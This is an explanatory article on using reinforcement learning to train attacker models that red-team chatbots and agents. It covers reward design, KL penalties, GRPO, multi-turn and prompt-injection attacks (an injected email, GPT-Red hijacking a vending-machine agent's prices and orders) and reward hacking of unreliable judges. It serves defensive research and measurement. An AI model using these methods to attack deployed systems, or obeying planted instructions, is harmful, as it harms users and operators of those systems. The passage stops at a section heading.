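# Training an adversarial policy against a language model with reinforcement learning: rewards, access to the target, and offensive outputs

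## What red teaming is and what reinforcement learning adds

Red teaming is deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developers can measure the failures or fix them. When the system is a language model, the inputs are text and so are most of the failures, such as an insult, a private telephone number or instructions that the developer meant the model to withhold. At first people searched by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to do the searching. One of the methods they tried was reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers now use this method on their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes its use on a browser agent,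 and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) presents an attacker model trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. Papers call the model under attack the target, the victim or the defender.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model trained only on large amounts of text will continue abusive text as readily as polite text, so the makers of chat models train them further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare replies, and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer, including refusals of some requests. Whoever deploys the model can also add a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the conversation starts.

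These measures change how likely each reply is, so an unlikely reply can still occur. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a 2023 chat model. The model failed on none of them when it replied once to each, but failed at least once on half of them when it replied a hundred times to each. Another language model judged the failures by grading how specific and convincing each answer was. Red teaming is the search for inputs that make such failures common.

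### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on the model's output. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and attacks by writing to the system.

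In a prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in material that the model processes for the user, such as an email, a web page, the output of a tool or a code repository. The user is innocent and may well be the one harmed. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one of the messages contains an instruction to send files to an outside address. The model receives the request and the email as a single sequence of tokens, and has no reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from the material it is meant to process.

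Writers use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the phrase for jailbreaks. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions, in which a jailbreak attacks the safety filters inside the model, while a prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases with the same flaw. Vassilev and colleagues instead call prompt injection "direct" when the main user supplies the competing instructions and "indirect" when a third party does, so a paper that reports on prompt injection without an adjective may mean either.

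Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in ways that matter for training an attacker. A jailbreaker writes the entire user message and usually tries to elicit forbidden text, which a judge then has to read and assess. A prompt injector controls only one fragment of what the target reads and often tries to cause an action, such as sending files, so a record of the target's actions shows whether the attack worked.

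### People as attackers

The standard cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. According to Perez and colleagues, hostile users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down within 16 hours. Researchers later paid people to attempt similar provocations. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier (a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable) would let through. The workers attacked only the classifier, not a chatbot, and retraining on their messages made the classifier harder to fool.

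In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers attack the chatbot itself by conversing naturally with it while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. Each conversation ran to 14 turns, with the worker speaking first. After every bot message, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and guessed what share of the population would find it unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, holds 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive. The bots wrote a third of those, and the workers wrote the rest.

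The effort did expose behaviour that seldom appears in ordinary conversation. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) used 180 examples from the collection to test chatbots. For a small chatbot with 90 million parameters, 19% of replies to these examples were flagged by at least one detection tool, compared with 1% of replies to safe inputs. Anthropic has since released its own dataset of human attacks.

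The most obvious limit of human red teaming is cost, since every conversation takes a worker's time and then that of three checkers. A more serious limit is coverage, because people try only what they think of and the possible inputs are endless. Perez and colleagues called human testing effective but expensive, and said it found too few failures with too little variety. Four years later, OpenAI made much the same complaint and added that human exercises cannot supply enough attacks to train a more robust model.

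It is hard to measure how much human red teamers miss, but OpenAI has one comparison. On a set of prompt-injection scenarios not used in GPT-Red's training, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers found one in 13%. OpenAI ran this test itself, on its own replica of a published contest, and such figures depend on how many tries each side gets. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers can carry out with little trouble, and is not yet strong at using images. OpenAI still uses human red teamers, and sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person devised and asks it for all the variations.

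### Counting successes

Percentages like these are attack success rates. In the simplest sense, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give, the rate is the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. Many papers count goals instead of single attempts. The attacker has *n* goals and up to *K* tries at each, and a goal counts as a success if any one of its tries passes:

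attack success rate = (number of goals with at least one success within *K* tries) ÷ *n*

The number of tries, *K*, can matter more than the quality of the attack. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

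The rate depends just as heavily on the scorer, which is whatever decides that a reply counts as a failure of the target. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and put them to three models. A scorer that only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, while the language-model grader put it at 2.7%. When they read one model's replies, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, and so contained neither a refusal nor anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the scorers measure it accurately. A success rate is nearly impossible to interpret unless the scorer and the number of tries are reported with it.

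### Getting attacks without reinforcement learning

Any case for reinforcement learning has to compare it with simpler ways to produce attacks. A person can write them, drawing on what has worked before. A language model can write them from an instruction or a few examples, with no change to its weights. Supervised training teaches a model to imitate attacks that have already succeeded. Search repeatedly alters a candidate attack by swapping tokens with the help of the target's gradients, combining parts of different candidates, or having a model rephrase the attack after each failure.

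All eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues compared come from this list and use no reinforcement learning, and some of them worked well. But a search usually has to start again for each new goal. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so the attacker keeps what it learned on one goal when it moves to the next. Unlike supervised imitation, reinforcement learning can also reward attacks that no one has written down before. It requires a very large number of attempts on the target and a scorer that can grade them all automatically.

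### Policy, action, reward, episode

A harmless example illustrates the four terms that describe most of the method. An attacker model talks to a chatbot and receives a *reward* of 1 whenever the chatbot's reply names a colour, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's message is its *action*. An *episode* is one complete attempt, which here consists of one message, one reply and one score but can also run over many turns. The attacker's *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each message it might send.

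To keep the arithmetic small, let there be only three possible messages. A question about sleep brings up a colour 5% of the time, one about gardens 50%, and one about flags 90%. At the start the policy picks them with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The expected reward is the chance of sending each message times the chance that it works, added up:

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.16

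Training runs many episodes, and after each batch it raises the probability of messages that scored above average and lowers the probability of the rest. Once the policy has moved to probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, the expected reward is 0.735, without anyone specifying in advance that flags were a good subject.

A real attacker writes its messages token by token, so its possible actions are practically unlimited, but training still increases the same quantity, expected reward. Two problems appear even in the toy version. A policy that asks about flags every time earns the highest possible expected reward, 0.90, because the reward gives no credit for finding a second route to the same result. And if the scorer only checks for colour words, a reply about orange juice gets full marks.

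### Where "adversarial policy" comes from

The term "adversarial policy" comes from work on games. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents against simulated robots that other researchers had already trained to play one-on-one contests. The aim was only to defeat one specific agent, not to be good at the game in general (Gleave, interviewed on the podcast AXRP, 2020).

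They held the victim fixed, as a developer does with a model that has passed its tests and gone into service. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its weights or activations. Fixing the victim simplifies the problem a good deal. In a two-player game the next state *s′* depends on the current state and on both players' actions:

*s′* ~ *T*(*s*, *a*<sub>attacker</sub>, *a*<sub>victim</sub>)

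If the victim's policy never changes, its action is a random draw that depends on *s*, so it can be included in *T* as part of how the world responds. The attacker then faces a one-player problem, to which ordinary reinforcement learning applies. It still has to learn by trial because it does not know the victim's policy. The attacker's reward came only at the end of each episode, and was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

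In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner toppled over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner, and the blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of these games. Training the adversary took 20 million steps, under 3% of what the victims had received.

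The adversaries did worse than normal opponents against two of the three victims in a sumo game where a player who falls over loses immediately. Retraining the runner against its adversary cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%, but a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had.

A frozen chatbot can take the runner's place with little change to the set-up. Its replies become part of the environment, and the attacker needs only to send messages and read the answers. The attacker can be scored at the end. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that the victims were strong on average but extremely poor in the worst case, which a person would have struggled to find by hand because the adversaries do not look like challenging opponents. Human red teaming has the same coverage problem. A trained attacker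 gives a lower bound on how exploitable its target is, and its failure proves little because a better attacker might exist.

The blocker could affect the runner's observations only by moving its own body, whereas a jailbreaker writes the target's input directly. Gleave and colleagues found victims more vulnerable when the adversary controlled more of what they observed (24 dimensions of joint position against 15). This hints that text is a favourable medium for attack, though two robot bodies are thin evidence. The larger difference is in the reward. The simulator can detect whether the runner crossed the line, but a conversation has no equivalent test, so whoever trains an attacker against a chatbot must first decide what counts as a win and then build something that can recognise one.

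## How attacking a language model becomes a reinforcement-learning environment

Training an attacker against a chatbot requires a scorer, but it also requires specifying what information the attacker has before it writes, what it can do, what happens next and when an attempt ends. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) sets this out as a Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem in which each choice changes the situation for later choices.

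The state is the conversation so far, and an action is a message that the attacker adds to it. The transition is the target's reply. The target draws its reply one token at a time, so the probability of a particular reply *v* to message *a* in state *s* is a product over the reply's tokens:

*T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *P*(*v*<sub>1</sub> | *s*, *a*) × *P*(*v*<sub>2</sub> | *s*, *a*, *v*<sub>1</sub>) × …

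Here *P* stands for the target's probabilities, and the next state *s′* is the old conversation with the message and the reply appended. As with the robot victims, the attacker doesn't need to know *P*. It samples from *P* by sending messages, so it needs no gradient from the target. Because the replies are random, training increases the average reward over the replies that a message could get.

Most attackers also have a goal, such as eliciting a particular piece of forbidden text. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) includes the goal in the state, along with the attacker's private reasoning before each message. The target receives only the messages and its own earlier replies. In this set-up, an episode ends when a classifier judges that the target has given a harmful reply relevant to the goal, or after five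 turns. The reward is 1 if the classifier's score passed 0.5 at any turn, and 0 otherwise.

An action can also be a single token. A message of 20 tokens then takes 20 steps, and the first 19 only make the message longer. The target replies after the last step, and the scorer then scores the result. Training has to work at the level of tokens because a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so every method needs a way to spread one score over all the tokens of a message.

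### One message and one reply

In the simplest environment, an episode ends after a single exchange. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. Each episode starts from an empty conversation, and the reward is a classifier's probability that the reply is toxic.

No message here affects any later one, so most parts of a Markov decision process are not needed. Belaire and colleagues classify such work as a *contextual bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler picks a machine, collects whatever it pays and picks again, and the choice does not alter the machines. "Contextual" means that the gambler gets some information before choosing. For an attacker, that information could be the goal.

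A one-step problem is much easier to learn because only one message could have earned the reward. However, the attacker has to put the whole attack into that message, since it cannot respond to anything the target writes.

### Expected reward minus a penalty

An attacker that simply maximised expected reward would repeat its best message, like the toy attacker that asks only about flags. It might also drift into strings that no person would type. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning:

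maximise E[*r*] − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>)

E[*r*] is the expected reward, *π* is the attacker's policy and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(*π*(*x*) / *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)) over messages *x* that the attacker writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the attacker shifts towards messages that the reference model would rarely produce. The weight *β* sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

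This objective has an exact solution, which Yun and colleagues give for the single-turn case:

*π*\*(*x*) ∝ *π*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) × exp(*R*(*x*) / *β*)

where *R*(*x*) is the average reward for message *x*. The toy attacker began by asking about sleep, gardens and flags with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. With *β* = 0.5 the ideal policy changes these to about 0.55, 0.26 and 0.19, for an expected reward of 0.33. With *β* = 0.1 it asks about flags 94.5% of the time and about sleep in 0.3% of episodes, for an expected reward of 0.88. Lowering the penalty buys reward at the expense of variety.

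The formula also limits how far the attacker can get from its starting point. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can raise the probability of a perfect attack relative to a useless one by a factor of at most exp(1/*β*), which is about 7 when *β* = 0.5 and about 22,000 when *β* = 0.1. An attack that the reference model would write once in a billion messages stays rare in either case. Real training only approximates this solution, but the choice of reference model still matters a lot. The scale of the reward matters too, because the same *β* restrains the attacker more when rewards are smaller.

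### Advantage actor-critic

Training favours messages that score above average. If every message in a batch scores between 0.6 and 0.8, making each one more likely in proportion to its raw score mostly reinforces whatever the attacker was already doing. Training therefore usually subtracts the reward the attacker could have expected from the reward each message earned, and the difference is called the *advantage*.

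Actor-critic methods train the policy, called the actor, alongside a second network, the critic, which predicts that expected reward. If the critic predicts 0.3 partway through a message and the message ends up scoring 0.8, the advantage at that point is 0.5, and the update makes the attacker's choice of token more likely. Perez and colleagues used a version called synchronous advantage actor-critic, in which the critic predicted the final reward at every token. To save memory, the critic shared the attacker's layers, with a small network on top, and training left the first 64 of the attacker's 80 layers unchanged.

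### The founding experiment

Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot they made by giving a hand-written prompt to Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, at the same size. To score replies, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset to recognise offensive utterances. Each episode consisted of one question, intended to open a conversation, and one reply.

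They compared four ways to get the questions:

- **Zero-shot.** The attacker continued a prompt that asked for a list of questions to put to someone. Half a million distinct questions drew 18,444 offensive replies.
- **Few-shot.** The prompt also contained five of those questions, chosen at random but with a strong preference for ones that had drawn offensive replies.
- **Supervised.** The attacker trained for one pass on the zero-shot questions that had worked.
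- **Reinforcement learning.** Training started from the supervised attacker and rewarded offensive replies on a logarithmic scale, with a fixed reward of −3 for any output that lacked a question mark.

For the last method, Perez and colleagues weighted the KL penalty by *α* and the actor-critic term by 1 − *α*, so *α*/(1 − *α*) is roughly equivalent to *β*. They ran the method with three values of *α*.

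| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
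| Paid human attackers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Self-BLEU measures how closely the wording of each question matches the most similar of 1,000 others from the same source, so a higher score means more repetition.

At the strongest penalty, the questions produced by reinforcement learning provoked offensive replies slightly more often than questions written by people, and were about as varied. As *α*/(1 − *α*) falls by about a third, from 0.67 at the strongest penalty to 0.43 at the weakest, the share of offensive replies triples. Most of the loss of variety comes with the first reduction in the penalty. At the weakest penalty, *α* = 0.3, the attacker had converged on rewording a single hypothetical question, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

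A question about becoming invisible already appears among the zero-shot questions that Perez and colleagues grouped by topic to see why the chatbot failed, so reinforcement learning did not discover that hypothetical either. It exploited the weakness far more often than untrained sampling had. This helps show how badly a target can fail on a given subject, but is much less useful for finding new subjects.

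Simpler methods also come closer to reinforcement learning than the table shows. Perez and colleagues repeated the zero-shot and few-shot methods with a 7-billion-parameter attacker. At its most aggressive few-shot setting, it drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7. That nearly matches the success rate of the mildest reinforcement-learning run, with more varied questions and no training. However, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the trained attacker. Still, the experiment clearly favors reinforcement learning only at success rates that the other methods did not reach. The same classifier supplied the reward and counted the offensive replies, so the highest rates may include some replies that it wrongly labeled offensive.

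Later researchers kept the basic loop but changed most of its parts. The 2022 attacker aimed only to get an offensive reply of some kind. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reinforcement-learning attackers had until then depended on a good toxicity classifier. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which presents that research, a language model first proposes specific goals, such as getting advice on a particular crime, and a separate attacker then trains to achieve each one. The scorer can then check whether the reply meets the specific goal, rather than whether it is offensive in general.

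The model that training starts from has also changed. Gopher had learned only to continue text, whereas a modern chat model often refuses to write attacks. Guo and colleagues therefore first trained theirs to imitate 397 attack conversations, partly to make it refuse less. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) started from a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b that someone else had already altered to remove most of its refusals.

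### Comparing attacks on the same goal

Critics have also largely fallen out of use. In a common form of actor-critic training, the critic is another copy of the language model, which takes up memory and must be trained. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead has the attacker write several attacks on the same goal and calculates each attack's advantage by comparing its reward with the others'. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory for one set of weights but usually requires many more samples per prompt, because the comparison is the only source of information.

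Liu and colleagues, who work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, use a simple form of the method against guardrails for financial services. In each round their attacker gets four goals and writes 12 attacks on each, and a run lasts 50 rounds. The advantage of attack *i* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*) / (*σ* + 0.1)

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that goal.

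Suppose four attacks score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.3, and the attacks differ from it by −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The squares of those differences average 0.085, so the standard deviation is about 0.29, and the divisor is about 0.39. The best attack gets an advantage of 0.5 / 0.39, or about 1.28. The others get about −0.51, −0.51 and −0.26. Training then makes every token of the best attack more likely and every token of the other three less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The third attack becomes less likely even though it scored twice as high as each of the first two, because its score is still below the mean.

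The 0.1 in the divisor matters when the scores are close together. If three attacks score 0.10 and the fourth scores 0.12, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 without the added constant and 0.14 with it. The 1.73 is slightly more than the attack that scored 0.8 would get without the constant. The smaller advantage is more sensible because a difference of 0.02 may be only noise in the scorer.

If all four attacks get the same score, whether they all failed or all succeeded, every advantage is zero because no score differs from the mean. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) states the general result that such a group contributes no gradient except from the KL term. Liu and colleagues drop any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001.

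This problem is especially serious for attackers because a well-defended target refuses nearly everything. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the reward is either 1 or 0, 89% of groups of 12 attacks will contain no success and give the attacker nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues use graded scores instead, so a reply that partly engages with the request earns more than a flat refusal. They also start with goals that come with detailed scaffolding and introduce vaguer ones as the attacker begins to succeed.

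*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that if training discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, the advantage estimates from the remaining groups are biased. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. At a 1% success rate, the groups of 12 that remain contain about 9% successes on average, so the goal looks easier than it is and each success gets too little credit.

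Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much the attacker learns from each goal. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), with pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, a goal on which the attacker succeeds with probability *p* produces an expected gradient of √(*p*(1 − *p*)) with the division and *p*(1 − *p*) without it. Relative to a goal with a 50% success rate, the division raises the weight of a goal at 1% from about a twenty-fifth to about a fifth. Someone training an attacker may well want the extra weight on difficult goals, but the division gives the same increase to goals on which the attacker almost always succeeds.

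*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers a case where every attempt in a group succeeds and the trainer adds invented failures. The real successes then regain a positive advantage, which increases with each failure added, but a larger advantage does not improve performance.

### A small learner that picks the ingredients

All the methods so far change the weights of a language model. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacker's weights fixed and trains a network of about 2,200 weights to choose the attacker's instructions. Each instruction combines one of 50,500 harmful requests with one or more of 13,311 jailbreak tactics, all taken from the public collection WildJailbreak. With two tactics, there are more than 8 trillion combinations. An earlier method, WildTeaming, draws combinations at random.

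In each trial, the system draws 500 random combinations and represents every request and tactic by ten numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each combination, the small network predicts the reward and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The system then draws a random score around the prediction, with a wider spread where the uncertainty is greater, and selects the combination with the highest score. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, lets the system try poorly explored combinations without using many trials on ones that reliably fail. The attacker model writes an attack from the selected combination's instruction, the target replies, a classifier judges the reply, and the system updates the network. The system then retires any combination that succeeded, so the network has to find others like it.

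Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each of three targets, once with the network set to explore and once with it set to exploit what had worked.

| Target | Random combination | Small learner, exploring | Small learner, exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled the success rate of random combination, but this is true only of the exploiting setting. In the exploring setting, the gains were between about 35% and 77%. Even with the small network, a run of 10,000 trials took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, because three large models still have to write, reply and judge.

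The learner can discover that a target is weak against a certain family of tactics in the collection, but it cannot add new tactics. This limit may not matter much to a company that wants to know which documented attacks work on its own model. The results for all three targets come from one automatic classifier, though Zymet and colleagues checked some of them with a second.

### Several turns

When an episode runs to several turns, the attacker can react to what the target writes, so this is no longer a bandit problem. An opening message may earn no reward itself but make a later one succeed. Belaire and colleagues therefore train a critic to estimate the value of a whole line of conversation by adding the reward for the current turn to a discounted estimate of future rewards.

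One method divides the attacker into two policies. The first reads the conversation and the goal and writes a short guide, such as a persona to adopt. The second writes the message from the guide, token by token, without receiving the goal. The reward at each turn is the harmfulness of the target's reply minus the harmfulness of the attacker's message, so it is highest when a mild question gets a harmful answer. To assign credit to each token, the method compares the message's score with its score when that token is masked.

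Guo and colleagues use a group-relative method without a critic. Their reward covers the whole dialogue, so a poor opening gets full credit if the attacker recovers later. To make the comparisons more precise, they let dialogues branch. At every turn the attacker writes four candidate messages and the target answers each, so many dialogues in a group share a beginning and differ only from some turn onwards. Without pruning, this would produce 1,024 dialogues after five turns, so they remove branches that stray from the goal or break the required format, and cap the number that continue.

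Training had a side effect that might have been harder to see in one-step versions. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker almost always wrote its reasoning and its message in the right format, but during training the share of malformed outputs rose above 70%. About 60% of the early dialogues failed, and Guo and colleagues suspect that each failure made all its tokens less likely, including formatting tokens that hadn't contributed to the failure. They solved the problem by leaving the formatting tokens out of the update whenever the advantage was negative.

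The attacker eventually succeeded on an average of 81.5% of goals against 12 models it had not trained on. The best earlier method tested, which also works over several turns, succeeded on about 37%.

*RedTWIZ* (2025) trains a small planner to guide attacks over several turns. At each turn, the planner receives a numerical summary of the dialogue and outputs a vector that steers an attacker model. Each episode opens with a greeting from the target. The original greeting asked the attacker how its day was going, which often led the two models into small talk, so the researchers replaced it.

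The choice of whether the target remembers the conversation also has a large effect. Belaire and colleagues complain that many set-ups refine an attack over several rounds but send each version to the target as if it were the first. They argue that this inflates success rates, because a target with the full history could notice the escalation. For the results to apply to a real chatbot, the target needs the same memory as the chatbot.

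### Targets behind filters and targets with tools

A deployed product may have an input filter that blocks a message before the model replies. If blocked messages and refusals both earn no reward, the attacker gets no credit for learning to pass the filter. A group of attacks in which half passed the filter but were refused gets the same rewards as a group in which all were blocked. For products with such a filter, Liu and colleagues give a blocked message the lowest score and a message that gets a reply at least an intermediate score, even if the attack goes no further.

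Giving the target tools changes the environment more. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser views web pages, clicks and types for its user. One action by the attacker, such as planting a sentence on a page, may set off a long series of steps by the target, most of which don't involve the attacker. The state includes files, pages and tool results, and the attacker may see very little of it.

OpenAI attaches a threat model to each environment in which it trains GPT-Red, specifying what the attacker controls, such as part of a local file or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack. The targets learn to resist attacks while GPT-Red learns to attack them.

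After training, OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its objectives: changing the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

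## Rewarding the attacker for a real failure

The price shows whether an attack on a vending machine worked. Most attackers, however, try to elicit text, so a program has to read the target's reply and score it. If the program regularly mistakes harmless replies to a certain phrasing for harmful ones, that phrasing earns a high reward, and training makes the attacker use it more often. Gaining reward without achieving what the reward's designer wanted is usually called *reward hacking*.

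Scoring errors do the most damage early in training, when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the scorer flags all of them but also flags 2% of the failed attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, it flags 298, of which only 100 worked, so about two thirds of the attacks that training reinforces are failed ones. The scorer's *precision*, the share of flagged attacks that really worked, is 34% here.

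### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a probability, usually fast enough to score every attempt. Perez and colleagues used one that agreed with the human labels in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue 84.5% of the time. Its input included the conversation as well as the reply, since a "yes" may be harmless or offensive depending on the question. They found that classifiers given only the reply did poorly.

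A classifier may learn cues that its makers never intended. The one Perez and colleagues used flagged 3.5 times as many questions from the attacker as replies from the chatbot. In its training data, paid attackers had always spoken first, so messages in odd-numbered positions were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive, and the classifier had learned to rely on position. Putting "Hello" before each question, which moved the question to second place, removed the excess. This error did not affect the reward, because the chatbot's reply always came second. A similar quirk in how the classifier scored replies would have distorted the reward used in training.

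Offensiveness classifiers can also be biased, and they can miss real failures. Perez and colleagues consider misses worse than false alarms, because a whole type of failure may go unnoticed. They suggest lowering the probability threshold for counting a reply as offensive, though this produces more false alarms. In reinforcement learning, a miss also means that a successful attack gets no reward, so training steers the attacker away from the weakness it found.

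### Fixed rules

A fixed rule tests for a pattern. Perez and colleagues wrote such rules to find email addresses, phone numbers, US social security numbers and home addresses in the chatbot's replies. The phone number rule checks for digits in the American format, but not whether the number belongs to anybody. To detect whether a target has leaked its confidential instructions, Liu and colleagues look for eight consecutive words or tokens that also appear in those instructions. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the test would miss a leak if the target paraphrased its instructions.

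Rules take little compute, give the same answer every time, and make errors that are easy to understand. But they are also easy to exploit when the pattern they check for is only loosely connected to the harm, as the malware experiment below shows.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge can apply any criterion that someone can put into words. *PISmith* (2026), which trains attackers against prompt-injection defences, gives its judge the injected task and the target's reply, and the judge returns yes or no for whether the reply follows the task. Other judges return grades. This flexibility has made judges the default scorer for new kinds of attack. Developers usually justify them by their high agreement with human raters.

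*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) questions whether that agreement holds under attack. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies. People then rated the 6,642 replies it had classed as harmful and found only 1,437 of them, or about 22%, to be harmful. (The paper prints 78%, which by its own counts is the harmless share.) The raters were fairly generous to the attacks, because they counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

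The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset in which half the replies were actually harmful, and report that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge had already classed every reply in the test as harmful, so the subset contained none of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to disputed replies. But those replies are the ones that matter for training an attacker, because it earns its reward from replies that a judge has classed as harmful.

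Repeated attempts make the problem worse. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning also makes thousands of attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that produced false successes.

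The paper proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. If an attack's reported rate is 60% and the judge's precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 30%. The correction removes false successes but does not add back the real ones that the judge missed.

### Checks on what the target did

When the attacker's goal is to make the target take an action, a program can check whether the action was carried out. AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, gives the target tools in simulated banking, travel, workspace and Slack environments, and a function checks whether the target carried out the injected instruction. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses this check as the main part of the attacker's reward. The tone of the target's reply doesn't affect the check, nor does a false claim that it followed the instruction.

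Such a check is strict because it requires the target to make a particular tool call with the right details. If the target sends the right file to a mistyped address, the attack counts as a failure even though the attacker had clearly taken control. The check also works only if the experimenter can read the environment's state and the goal has a definite end state.

When the goal is more open-ended, a judge can read the record of what the target did. *SynChain* (2026) scores attacks on computer-operating agents this way and tests the judge on 100 execution records. The researchers drew the records at random without regard to outcome, and the people who reviewed them did not know the judge's verdicts. The judge and reviewers agreed on 96 records. In the other four, the judge reported a success that the reviewers rejected, an error that would reward an attacker for a failed attack. Judges did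 much worse on disputed text, though the samples are too different for a direct comparison.

### From probability to reward

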